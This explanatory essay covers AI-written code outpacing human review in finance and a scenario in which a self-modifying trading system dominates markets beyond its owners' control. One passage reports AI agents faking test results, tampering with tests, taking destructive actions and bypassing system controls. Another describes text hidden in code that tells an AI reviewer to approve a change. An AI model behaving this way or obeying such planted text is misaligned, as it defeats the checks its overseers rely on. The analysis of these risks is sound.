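# Code written faster than people can review it, and the case of an AI trader that takes over markets

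## The scenario and the terms it needs

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets by computer program. A trading algorithm decides on orders, or sends them, without a person approving each one. Many algorithms follow fixed rules, such as selling a thousand shares every minute until none remain, or buying on one exchange and selling on another whenever their prices differ. Others adjust their own rules by learning from past prices. People used to write the code for both kinds. AI systems can now write it too, faster than a team of programmers can read it, which has revived an old worry that a machine may act in ways its owners don't understand and can't stop.

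In the financial version of this worry, a trading firm asks an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, without approval at each step) to improve its trading code. The agent delivers a new version within the hour. The firm's programmers would need weeks to read it, but it tests well and a rival may be doing the same, so the firm deploys it unread. It earns money, so the firm lets it trade larger sums and lets the agent write each new version. Eventually the system becomes a self-modifying program, meaning one that changes its own code, or writes the code that replaces it, while in use. Its orders grow large enough to move prices. Then it does something its owners do not want, and they cannot work out from the code what it is doing. By the time they decide to switch it off, it has already done damage, or it holds so much of the market that switching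 it off would itself cause damage.

The scenario combines three claims. The first is that programs now produce more code per day than review capacity, which is the amount the available people can read with understanding in a day. The second is that losses can become ruinous within the intervention time, which runs from a system's first harmful action to the moment people or automatic limits stop it. The third is that one trader reaches market dominance, which is the ability to set prices, or to take a lasting majority of volume or profit, in a given market.

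These claims concern different quantities (lines of code per day, minutes, a share of a market), so one can be true without the others. A firm might run a million lines of unread code in a program that places one small order a day, and the lack of review would matter little. A ten-line program that is easy to read may send thousands of orders before its owner notices a mistake, and the broker Knight Capital made its ruinous loss of 2012 with software that its own staff had written. Market dominance doesn't require unread code or fast trading either, since rich people cornered commodity markets long before computers existed, through slow decisions that were easy to follow.

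The claims can still be causally connected. Engineers who have never read a program will probably take longer to find a fault in it, which lengthens intervention time, and a larger trader loses more each minute. But accepting one claim does not commit a reader to the others, and each rests on a different kind of evidence.

### Where the idea comes from

People worried about the speed of machines before electronic markets existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but warned that they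 may understand it only long after it has finished its task, so that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

His one piece of evidence came from the checkers programs of his day, which reviewed past games and changed the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them, even though that person knew the code well. This is a small, early case of a program changing how it acts while in use.

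Separately from his argument about understanding, Wiener argued that being able to change a machine's course is not enough to avert a disaster, because people may lack the information they need to know that they should act. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because they receive no signals about the position of their limbs. An owner with a working off switch may likewise not know when to use it.

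Wiener's commercial example is a bottle factory. Somebody programs it for maximum production, and the owner goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by the standards of a modern exchange, but it still runs faster than bad news reaches the owner. Wiener held that this sort of trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. The example also suggests that reviewing the code is not always enough. TheVP factory's program might have fit on one page, and the owner might have read and approved it, because the mistake was in the purpose. Wiener advised being quite sure of the purpose before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt, and letting understanding develop in step with performance.

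The claim that one trader outgrows the market has less support in earlier writing. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a newspaper article prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wanted readers to ask what they could do now to improve the odds of a good outcome. Haggstrom (2014) reproduced the relevant passage in a blog post, *transcendence trailer*. In it, they wrote that no physical law prevents machines from computing better than brains, and recalled the idea that such machines could redesign themselves repeatedly. They then said one can imagine such technology "outsmarting financial markets" and out-inventing human researchers. They were imagining one consequence of machines that already surpass people at nearly everything. They did not explain how a trading program would reach that level, and the passage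 is not evidence that a less capable program could take over a market.

People who discuss AI risk online have proposed trading as a more realistic example than the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. They wanted an application that would attract the best available AI and be prone to go wrong. Trading fits fairly well. Profit can be measured without a human judge, a slightly better program earns more almost at once, and a firm loses those earnings when a rival builds a better one, so no firm has an obvious point at which to stop improving.

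The proposal met objections. One was that a very capable system might make more money by founding a company than by trading shares. Another was that the fastest trading leaves no time for heavy computation, while in slower trading the program competes with professionals who are among the world's better forecasters. The reply about speed was that a learning system need not handle each order itself. It could run slowly in the background, setting the parameters of simple, fast programs and eventually designing them. The learning system would then produce code faster than people can review it, and the fast programs would trade faster than people can intervene. A firm could fix either problem without addressing the other.

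Even with such an advantage, a trader might not be able to keep growing. Wiener noted that strong players win by exploiting the known habits of particular opponents, and *Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (2026) gives formal reasons why no single strategy can win in every market. A strategy could still win in the markets that actually exist.

### One order, from the code to the clearing house

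An exchange keeps an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. For example, the book for one company's stock might show sellers offering 100 shares at $10.01, another 200 at $10.02 and 300 more at $10.05, while the highest offer to buy is $10.00. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and make their money from the gap between the two prices.

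A trading algorithm now sends an order to buy 500 shares at whatever price it takes. The exchange's computer matches the order with the cheapest offers first: 100 shares at $10.01, 200 at $10.02 and 200 at $10.05. The buyer pays $5,015, an average of $10.03 a share. At the $10.01 shown on the screen a moment earlier, 500 shares would have cost $5,005. The extra $10 comes from market impact, the unfavorable price change that a trader's own orders cause. Market impact depends on liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at $10.01, the order would not have moved the price.

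Suppose the buyer used $1,003 of its own money and borrowed the other $4,012. Trading with borrowed money is called leverage, and here the leverage is five to one. The $1,003 the buyer puts up as security is its margin. If the share price falls 10%, the buyer loses about $500, half of its own money. The broker then demands more margin. If the buyer cannot pay, the broker sells the shares, which in a thin order book pushes the price down again.

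A clearing house acts as buyer to the seller and seller to the buyer, so if one side fails before money and shares change hands, the other still receives what it bargained for. The clearing house collects margin from its members and can spread a loss that exceeds a failed member's margin among the other members. This protects the market from ordinary failures, but it is also one way a very large error could reach firms that never dealt with the trader who made it.

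In many software teams, a programmer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting approval. Colleagues read the lines removed and added, ask questions, and approve or refuse the change. A pull request might, for example, raise the largest order a trading program may send from 500 shares to 50,000. A colleague would probably spot this in seconds in a change of three lines, but might well miss it in a change of thirty thousand, or approve the whole change without reading it. Review capacity runs short at this stage, before any money is at stake, whereas intervention time starts only when the program has sent its first bad order.

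### How much finance has handed over

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys that the bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. It covers 196 firms, of which 105 answered the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents of some kind, and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy, so the shares below overlap. The counts of firms are calculated from the percentages.

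| What the agent may do | Share of full-survey firms | Roughly how many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy: certain actions need human approval | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

Firms are most cautious about using agents for trading. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee,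 which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited.

These answers do not mean that people place most orders by hand, because a question about AI agents leaves out conventional trading algorithms, which follow fixed rules and send orders without human approval. Writers on AI in markets often quote a figure of 60 to 70% of share trading volume. That figure usually covers all algorithmic trading, including algorithms with fixed rules, so it does not measure how much trading uses machine learning, let alone agents.

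Coding agents and productivity agents were the two most widely deployed types in the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) also contrasts firms' willingness to use agents for coding with their reluctance to let them execute trades. A bank can forbid AI to trade and still run trading software that AI wrote. The survey supports the first step of the scenario, in which AI writes code inside financial firms, but it gives no figure for how much of that code people read, so it doesn't show that the code goes live unread.

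Code can also go unread when no AI wrote it. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm that buys such a system may have no right to see the code, however many programmers it employs.

All this rests on self-reports from about a hundred firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participants rather than the whole sector, and that the mix of firms and questions has changed since the 2024 survey. There is less doubt about the trend, which the FCA's *Mills Review* describes as firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England writes that recent incidents have shown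 how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

### When unread code makes a distinct risk

Bad software cost traders money long before AI could write code, so a firm or regulator needs a way to tell whether unread code adds a danger of its own. One test is to imagine a twin of the system with the same code, market and money, but whose code competent people have read and understood. If the twin is no less dangerous and needs no different controls, the danger is still real, but it doesn't come from the code being unread, and hiring more reviewers is a poor use of the firm's money.

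Two systems with the same code would send the same orders in the same market, whether or not anyone had read it. Reading the code helps only if the readers then refuse the change, correct it, give the system less money, or recognise trouble sooner. So the comparison has to let them act on what they learned.

A reader would notice that somebody had raised the order limit from 500 shares to 50,000 and would correct it, so the twin whose code people read is safer. For both twins, though, the most useful control is a pre-trade control, an automatic check that blocks an order before it reaches the market if the order breaks a set limit. It would stop the oversized order in either case, provided that it sits outside the program and the program cannot change it.

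Wiener's examples suggest that reading the code helps less. The owner of the bottle factory could study the program all week and find that it does exactly what he asked. The checkers programmer had written the code and still lost, because the play depended on weights that the machine adjusted afterwards. A trading system that learns raises the same difficulty. Its code may describe only how it learns, with the resulting behaviour stored in numbers that no reviewer can interpret by eye. If the program rewrites itself, what reviewers know about it goes out of date with the next version.

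Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee is concerned that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent works as intended. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a related warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, about collusion between trading agents and threats to liquidity. A reviewer who understood every line of one firm's system would still know little about how it behaves alongside other firms' systems. According to Legal 500's summary of his November speech, Hall also doubts that the underlying problem is new, because people have always delegated decisions to agents whose aims differ from their own. He asked for governance, transparency and accountability under existing regulations instead of new ones.

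Reading code is most useful when its behaviour is rare or hidden, such as a branch that runs only when prices fall by a fifth and that no test triggered. Reading may also help after something has gone wrong. A kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones, works equally well whether or not people have read the code. But it leaves the firm holding everything the system had already bought, perhaps much of it with borrowed money, and whoever has to sell those holdings will want to know why the system bought them.

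## How code output outruns human review

To judge whether a pull request is right, a reviewer has to work out what the old code did, what the author wanted, and what else in the program depends on that code, because the added and removed lines mean little by themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty.

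The evidence that review prevents defects is decent but not overwhelming. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and three co-authors, which found that participation in review predicted software quality, measured by defects found after release. This is a correlation, and careful teams may both review code well and write it well. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford took a more sceptical view in their 2015 paper, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*.

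Good engineers miss bugs. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, ran an automated reviewer over its old code changes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. The test included only bugs that the company's engineers had missed, so it doesn't measure how many they caught.

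*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says that, besides finding defects, review is meant to share knowledge, train newcomers, keep people aware of what the rest of their team is doing, and support governance. A firm that stops reading its code loses these benefits and misses any defects its reviewers would have found.

### What ten people can read in a day

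Software engineers have studied how fast people read code since at least the 1970s, when IBM introduced formal code inspections. The usual rule of thumb is a few hundred lines an hour, for an hour or two at a stretch, because people who read faster or for longer find fewer defects per line. The rule is based on code that people wrote, and the right pace varies a lot with the difficulty of the program.

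Suppose a firm has ten reviewers, each of whom reads 300 lines an hour for two hours a day. Together they can review 6,000 lines a day. If AI agents write 20,000 lines a day, 14,000 go unread. To cover everything in the same two hours, each reviewer would have to read 1,000 lines an hour, or one line every 3.6 seconds instead of every 12. Or each could read for six hours and forty minutes a day, or the firm could employ 34 reviewers instead of ten.

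A firm that insists on review will see the unread changes pile up in a queue, and the delay becomes serious before the reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest model from queueing theory, changes arrive at random and take a random time to review. The average time from submission to approval is then 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both quantities in changes per day. For a team that can handle ten changes a day, the formula gives these values:

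| Changes arriving per day | Average time to approval | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

The delay grows so steeply because reviewers can't save up spare time. If they run out of changes to read on a quiet day, the idle hours don't help when fifteen changes arrive the next morning. At ten arrivals a day the average delay grows without limit, and at twelve the backlog grows by two changes every day. Real teams don't match the model exactly, since they can review urgent changes first or borrow a colleague. But a team that receives eight changes a day and clears them in half a day looks comfortable, even though a 25% rise in output would keep its queue from ever settling.

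### How much code AI writes

Google and Anthropic both publish figures for their own code. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the code that the company merges into its codebase went from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Other firms reported less when Fortune (2026) compared them in January. Microsoft's chief executive had put the share there at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in the journal *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the functions that US programmers published on GitHub in the language Python. (GitHub is the website where most open-source programmers keep and discuss their code.)

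These shares don't measure how much code people have left unread. Google says its developers review the 75%. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, now calls the figure "meaningless" because AI deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches.

Whether reviewers can keep up depends more on how much code there is than on who or what wrote it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines. Suppose an engineer in 2024 wrote code for five hours a day and read colleagues' changes for one. At the same pace, reading eight times as much code would take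 eight hours a day. Even if AI did all the writing and the engineer spent all six hours reading, a quarter of the code would go unread.

Code output is growing outside AI companies too. GitHub received roughly one billion commits (saved changes to a program) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI tools increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software that reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish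 a task. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for other people to use. Lines of code rose the most, to about 17 times the earlier level, while pull requests rose to 2.5 times, so the average pull request must have become several times longer.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At zero, extra code would be worthless without a matching increase in human work, while at very high values, code could replace that work. The estimate is near the bottom of this range, so the need for human work still keeps most of the extra code from being released.

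That is some comfort, but it may not apply to trading. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and a trading firm's code is usually of this kind. A public release involves work beyond review, such as packaging and documentation, which a trading firm can skip when it deploys a new version. Its managers can also drop review whenever the delay costs more than they think review is worth.

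### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a business software firm with several hundred engineers. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The firm set no limit on their spending on AI tools.

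At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed at the company over the same period, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, and some of their other methods give less. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause.

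Because the company also had more developers at work, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If average length grew in the same proportion, the number of lines per reviewer rose about three and a half times.

Human review did not keep pace with the three-and-a-half-fold increase in code output. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, by a rough calculation about nine times as many per month went without any human review.

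When the review load doubled, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, the same as before the rise, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the amount of careful review each person can do is fairly fixed.

An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a reviewer who reads a correct change closely may have nothing to add. He et al. also found that pull requests with the company's AI label drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. So the problem was too much code of every kind, rather than reviewers giving AI code less scrutiny because an AI wrote it.

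This company was AI-friendly, with generous budgets and many new code repositories. The effect of AI was small and uncertain in its older repositories. A bank with thirty-year-old trading software may see a smaller rise in output, and it may also have fewer people who can read the new code.

### Conflicting evidence from open source

There is more data on open-source projects, but the findings are less consistent. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing January to March 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. The amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate where the researchers found no sign of AI use, and to 36% where they did.

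But the share of pull requests that got a formal human review hardly changed. It was about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI and typically eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears if every contributor counts equally, however many pull requests they submit. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from these accounts, down from about half in early 2024.

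If a reviewer writes as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, comments per line will fall steeply even though the reviewer is no lazier. Comments per line can also fall because an automated reviewer has already dealt with the trivial mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues call their result suggestive of reduced attention, which seems about right. They also propose a remedy, regular oral examinations in which developers explain their work to independent auditors, so they have some interest in the problem being serious.

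Other researchers disagree even about the direction of change. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the pull requests by AI agents that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human work. This suggests that people trusted agents too readily at first and then became stricter. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, against 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

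*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests from people working with AI received no explicit review before projects closed them. It also reports that, among these people, contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers attract more comments than those from humans, although agents' pull requests also merge faster. They may merge faster because people give agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

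The studies suggest that people still look at most changes in well-run projects, but give each line less attention than they did two years ago. Where a few accounts submit hundreds of changes, most of those changes get no human review.

### What flat revert rates can show

If review became thinner and nothing went wrong, perhaps most of it was unnecessary. Data from the company in He and colleagues' study seem to support this. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes that caused trouble, fell slightly while output doubled. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which doesn't suggest that standards collapsed. Google's results were even better. In the four weeks after it launched its Argon system, engineers submitted 30% more changes and the company rolled back a third fewer, Pichai said, according to Mint's *Why Google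 CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*.

The simplest explanation, which could be true, is that code quality held. AI tools improved a great deal over this period, and automated reviewers catch real bugs. He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes than new features in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI code. They found no significant difference and concluded that quality did not drop suddenly.

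However, a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A fault that appears on the first day is likely to lead to a revert, but a fault in code that runs only during a market crash won't lead to one until there is a crash. A firm can therefore learn very little about such code from four weeks of rollbacks or two weeks of bug fixes.

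Rapid growth also makes the revert share look better than it is. For example, a company might merge 1,000 changes a month, of which 2% are bad, and take six months to discover and revert the bad ones. If it is merging 2,000 changes a month by then, the 20 reverts make up about 1% of that month's changes, even though 2% of changes are still bad. This distortion is small if most reverts come within days, as they probably do for ordinary bugs. It is largest for faults that surface late, which a trading firm has most reason to fear.

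If one change in a hundred is faulty and a firm triples its output, it gets three times as many faulty changes, even though the share stays the same. That may be worthwhile for a firm whose software helps businesses answer customers, because it also gets three times as many features. For a trading firm, whether it is worthwhile depends on the worst single fault, and any extra faulty change could be the one that ruins the firm.

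He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used their new speed to fix old problems, or they may have been repairing new faults in AI-written code. He and colleagues could not tell which without access to the company's list of reported bugs. Anthropic says that old problems did get fixed there. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, work that one engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

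Research on the code itself is just as divided. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which open-source projects that adopted the AI tool Cursor moved faster in the short term, but their code grew more complex in the long term. They also cite Popescu and colleagues, who found that code written by agents "churns" more, meaning that developers change it again more often. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, however, developers who took over code that others had written with AI found it no harder to maintain. None of this research counts outages, security breaches or money lost. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects and incidents, and Demirer and colleagues could infer quality only from ratings and downloads.

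AI agents also make some mistakes that careless people rarely make. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete work, faked test results, destructive actions and bypassed system controls. If an agent has tampered with a test, its change will pass that test. A person reading the code or an independent automated check might catch the tampering, but the revert rate will not reflect it until the fault does harm.

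### When nobody understands the whole system

A backlog is the most visible review failure and probably the least dangerous, because code waiting in a queue isn't trading. The danger comes from what a firm does to shorten the queue. At He and colleagues' company, reviews with comments never returned to their earlier speed, and the company kept pace by letting changes bypass human review, eventually approving some of them automatically.

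Approving code without reading it is harder to detect, since the record shows a name and a date either way. The firm may be worse off than if it had skipped the review openly, because managers who believe two people have read every change to the trading code may see no need to strictly limit the size of its orders.

The slowest failure is the loss of people who know how the parts fit together. Programmers used to learn this by writing code and reading what their colleagues wrote. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster. The developers were learning something new, so the results may apply less to experienced developers. But an OpenAI researcher, Daniel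 Selsam, has written "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, so reviewing each one separately can miss problems. One pull request might let a trading program place orders on a second exchange. Another might make it resend any order that gets no reply within a tenth of a second. If the second exchange normally takes longer than that to reply, the program will send the same order again and again. Ten changes form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs don't interact, and an experienced engineer knows which ones to worry about, but a reviewer who has approved twenty changes in an afternoon may not recognize them.

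A trading firm doesn't have to review all its code with equal care. Of the 20,000 new lines in the earlier example, perhaps only 3,000 can affect the orders that the program sends. The ten reviewers could read those twice and leave the rest to automated checks. He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may go without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer look at. But somebody has to identify those 3,000 lines. A change to how a shared library rounds numbers might alter the size of every order without looking like trading code, and someone who still understands the whole system is most likely to realise this.

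## Checking code that nobody has read

A firm may not need its programmers to read all of its code. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that AI agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people, and that firms should stop requiring a person to approve routine changes.

Monperrus points out that an agent can take in the whole file, its tests and the history of every function that a change touches, and that it works just as carefully at any hour. It can also write the explanations that colleagues used to pick up from review comments. He criticizes the usual arrangement, in which agents write code and people approve it. AI code tends to look right and pass its tests, and checking it properly is tiring, so people approve it without a careful review. Developers at large companies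 still spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the first agent's code, and call in a person only when the agent is unsure or the change crosses a set level of risk.

There is decent evidence that people approve code without reviewing it carefully. Approvals without comment roughly doubled at the company He and colleagues studied. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and co-authors in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time, although Agarwal and colleagues' own data suggest the opposite.

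But evidence that people check code poorly doesn't show that agents check it well. Monperrus offers no new data. His most direct evidence is SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, of which the best agents resolve more than 80%. Agents succeed on SWE-bench by writing a repair that passes the project's tests, whereas a reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has reported. The studies of automated review he cites, from 2022 and 2023, found agents' comments about as good as those of trained people. He also argues that people rarely catch deep bugs in review, so matching them is a low standard.

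Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code that a named person must answer for. Much of the code that sends a trading firm's orders fits at least one of these categories. In the earlier example of a firm that produces 20,000 lines a day, his argument applies better to the other 17,000, provided somebody has sorted the lines correctly.

*AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) defends human approval, partly because an engineer woken by an alarm at 2 am may have to repair code that nobody can explain. It gives the example of the maintainers of the programming language OCaml, who refused a 13,000-line AI-written change because none of them had time to review it. But it too asks developers to supply test results and other evidence with every change, so both sides rely heavily on checks other than reading the code.

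### Tests and replays

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected answers. If every test passes, the firm knows that the program gave the right answers on those inputs, but it knows little about any others. A suite might test orders of 1, 100 and 500 shares but not the fraction of a share left over after a stock split. Tests are even weaker when the same agent wrote the code and the tests, because it can repeat a misunderstanding in both. If the agent assumes that prices arrive in dollars when the exchange sends cents, its tests will probably use dollars too.

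A firm can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. Nobody has to write down the expected answers, so the firm can use a whole year of recorded market data. This works well for a change that shouldn't affect behaviour, such as a translation into another programming language. It can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the new version is supposed to trade differently, a difference in its orders doesn't show that anything is wrong.

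Recorded prices cause a further problem, because they reflect only the orders that traders sent at the time. Suppose the old version bought 500 shares one morning and the new version would have bought 5,000. The recording shows how the market responded to 500. After that order, the replay tests the new version against prices that its own trading would have changed. The firm can simulate the market's response instead, but the result is then only as accurate as the simulator.

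### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

An AI reviewer guarantees nothing about any particular change. At best, the firm knows roughly what share of flaws the reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of flaws get past both. If each misses a share p of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, that share is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

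| Correlation between misses | Share of flaws that both miss | Flaws that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

One reviewer alone would miss 100 of the 1,000 flaws. At a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer would catch fewer than half of those 100. Misses correlate because some flaws are harder to detect than others, and models trained on similar data tend to have trouble with the same ones.

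Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. He proposes requiring approval from several agents built on different models, and giving security checks to specialised models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that using different models is enough. It compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, models that erred at random would do so a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study tested multiple-choice questions and the screening of job applicants, so it doesn't give a correlation for code review, and the 0.5 above is only an illustration.

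More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two independent reviewers each object to 5% of sound changes, together they hold up almost 10%. Engineers who regularly override false alarms may also override a real alarm.

People and AI reviewers miss different things. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the past bugs that the company's engineers missed, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer to a human one. Before dropping the human reviewer, though, a firm would need to know how many bugs a person would catch after the AI had finished, and Anthropic's figure doesn't measure that.

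Somebody can also manipulate an AI reviewer in a way that wouldn't work on a person, by hiding a comment or other text in the code that tells the reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus says nobody has fully solved this problem.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and it kept crashing and leaking memory. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner used an unreleased Claude model to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic and estimates that the job would have taken three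 engineers about a year.

No person could have read the code at that pace. At 300 lines an hour, a reader would need about 1,785 hours for the original code and about 3,364 hours for the 1,009,272 lines added by the change Sumner merged. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, compared with the five a reader would cover.

Sumner relied on several layers of checks instead. He first worked out a guide with Claude for translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three files. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, without seeing the writer's reasoning. They caught, for instance, code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory while another library was still using it.

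The compiler then found about 16,000 errors. Bun's existing test suite came next, with about 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests were usable because they are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, and merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six platforms. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says writing the code took about two days, so most of the 11 days went on getting it to compile and pass the tests.

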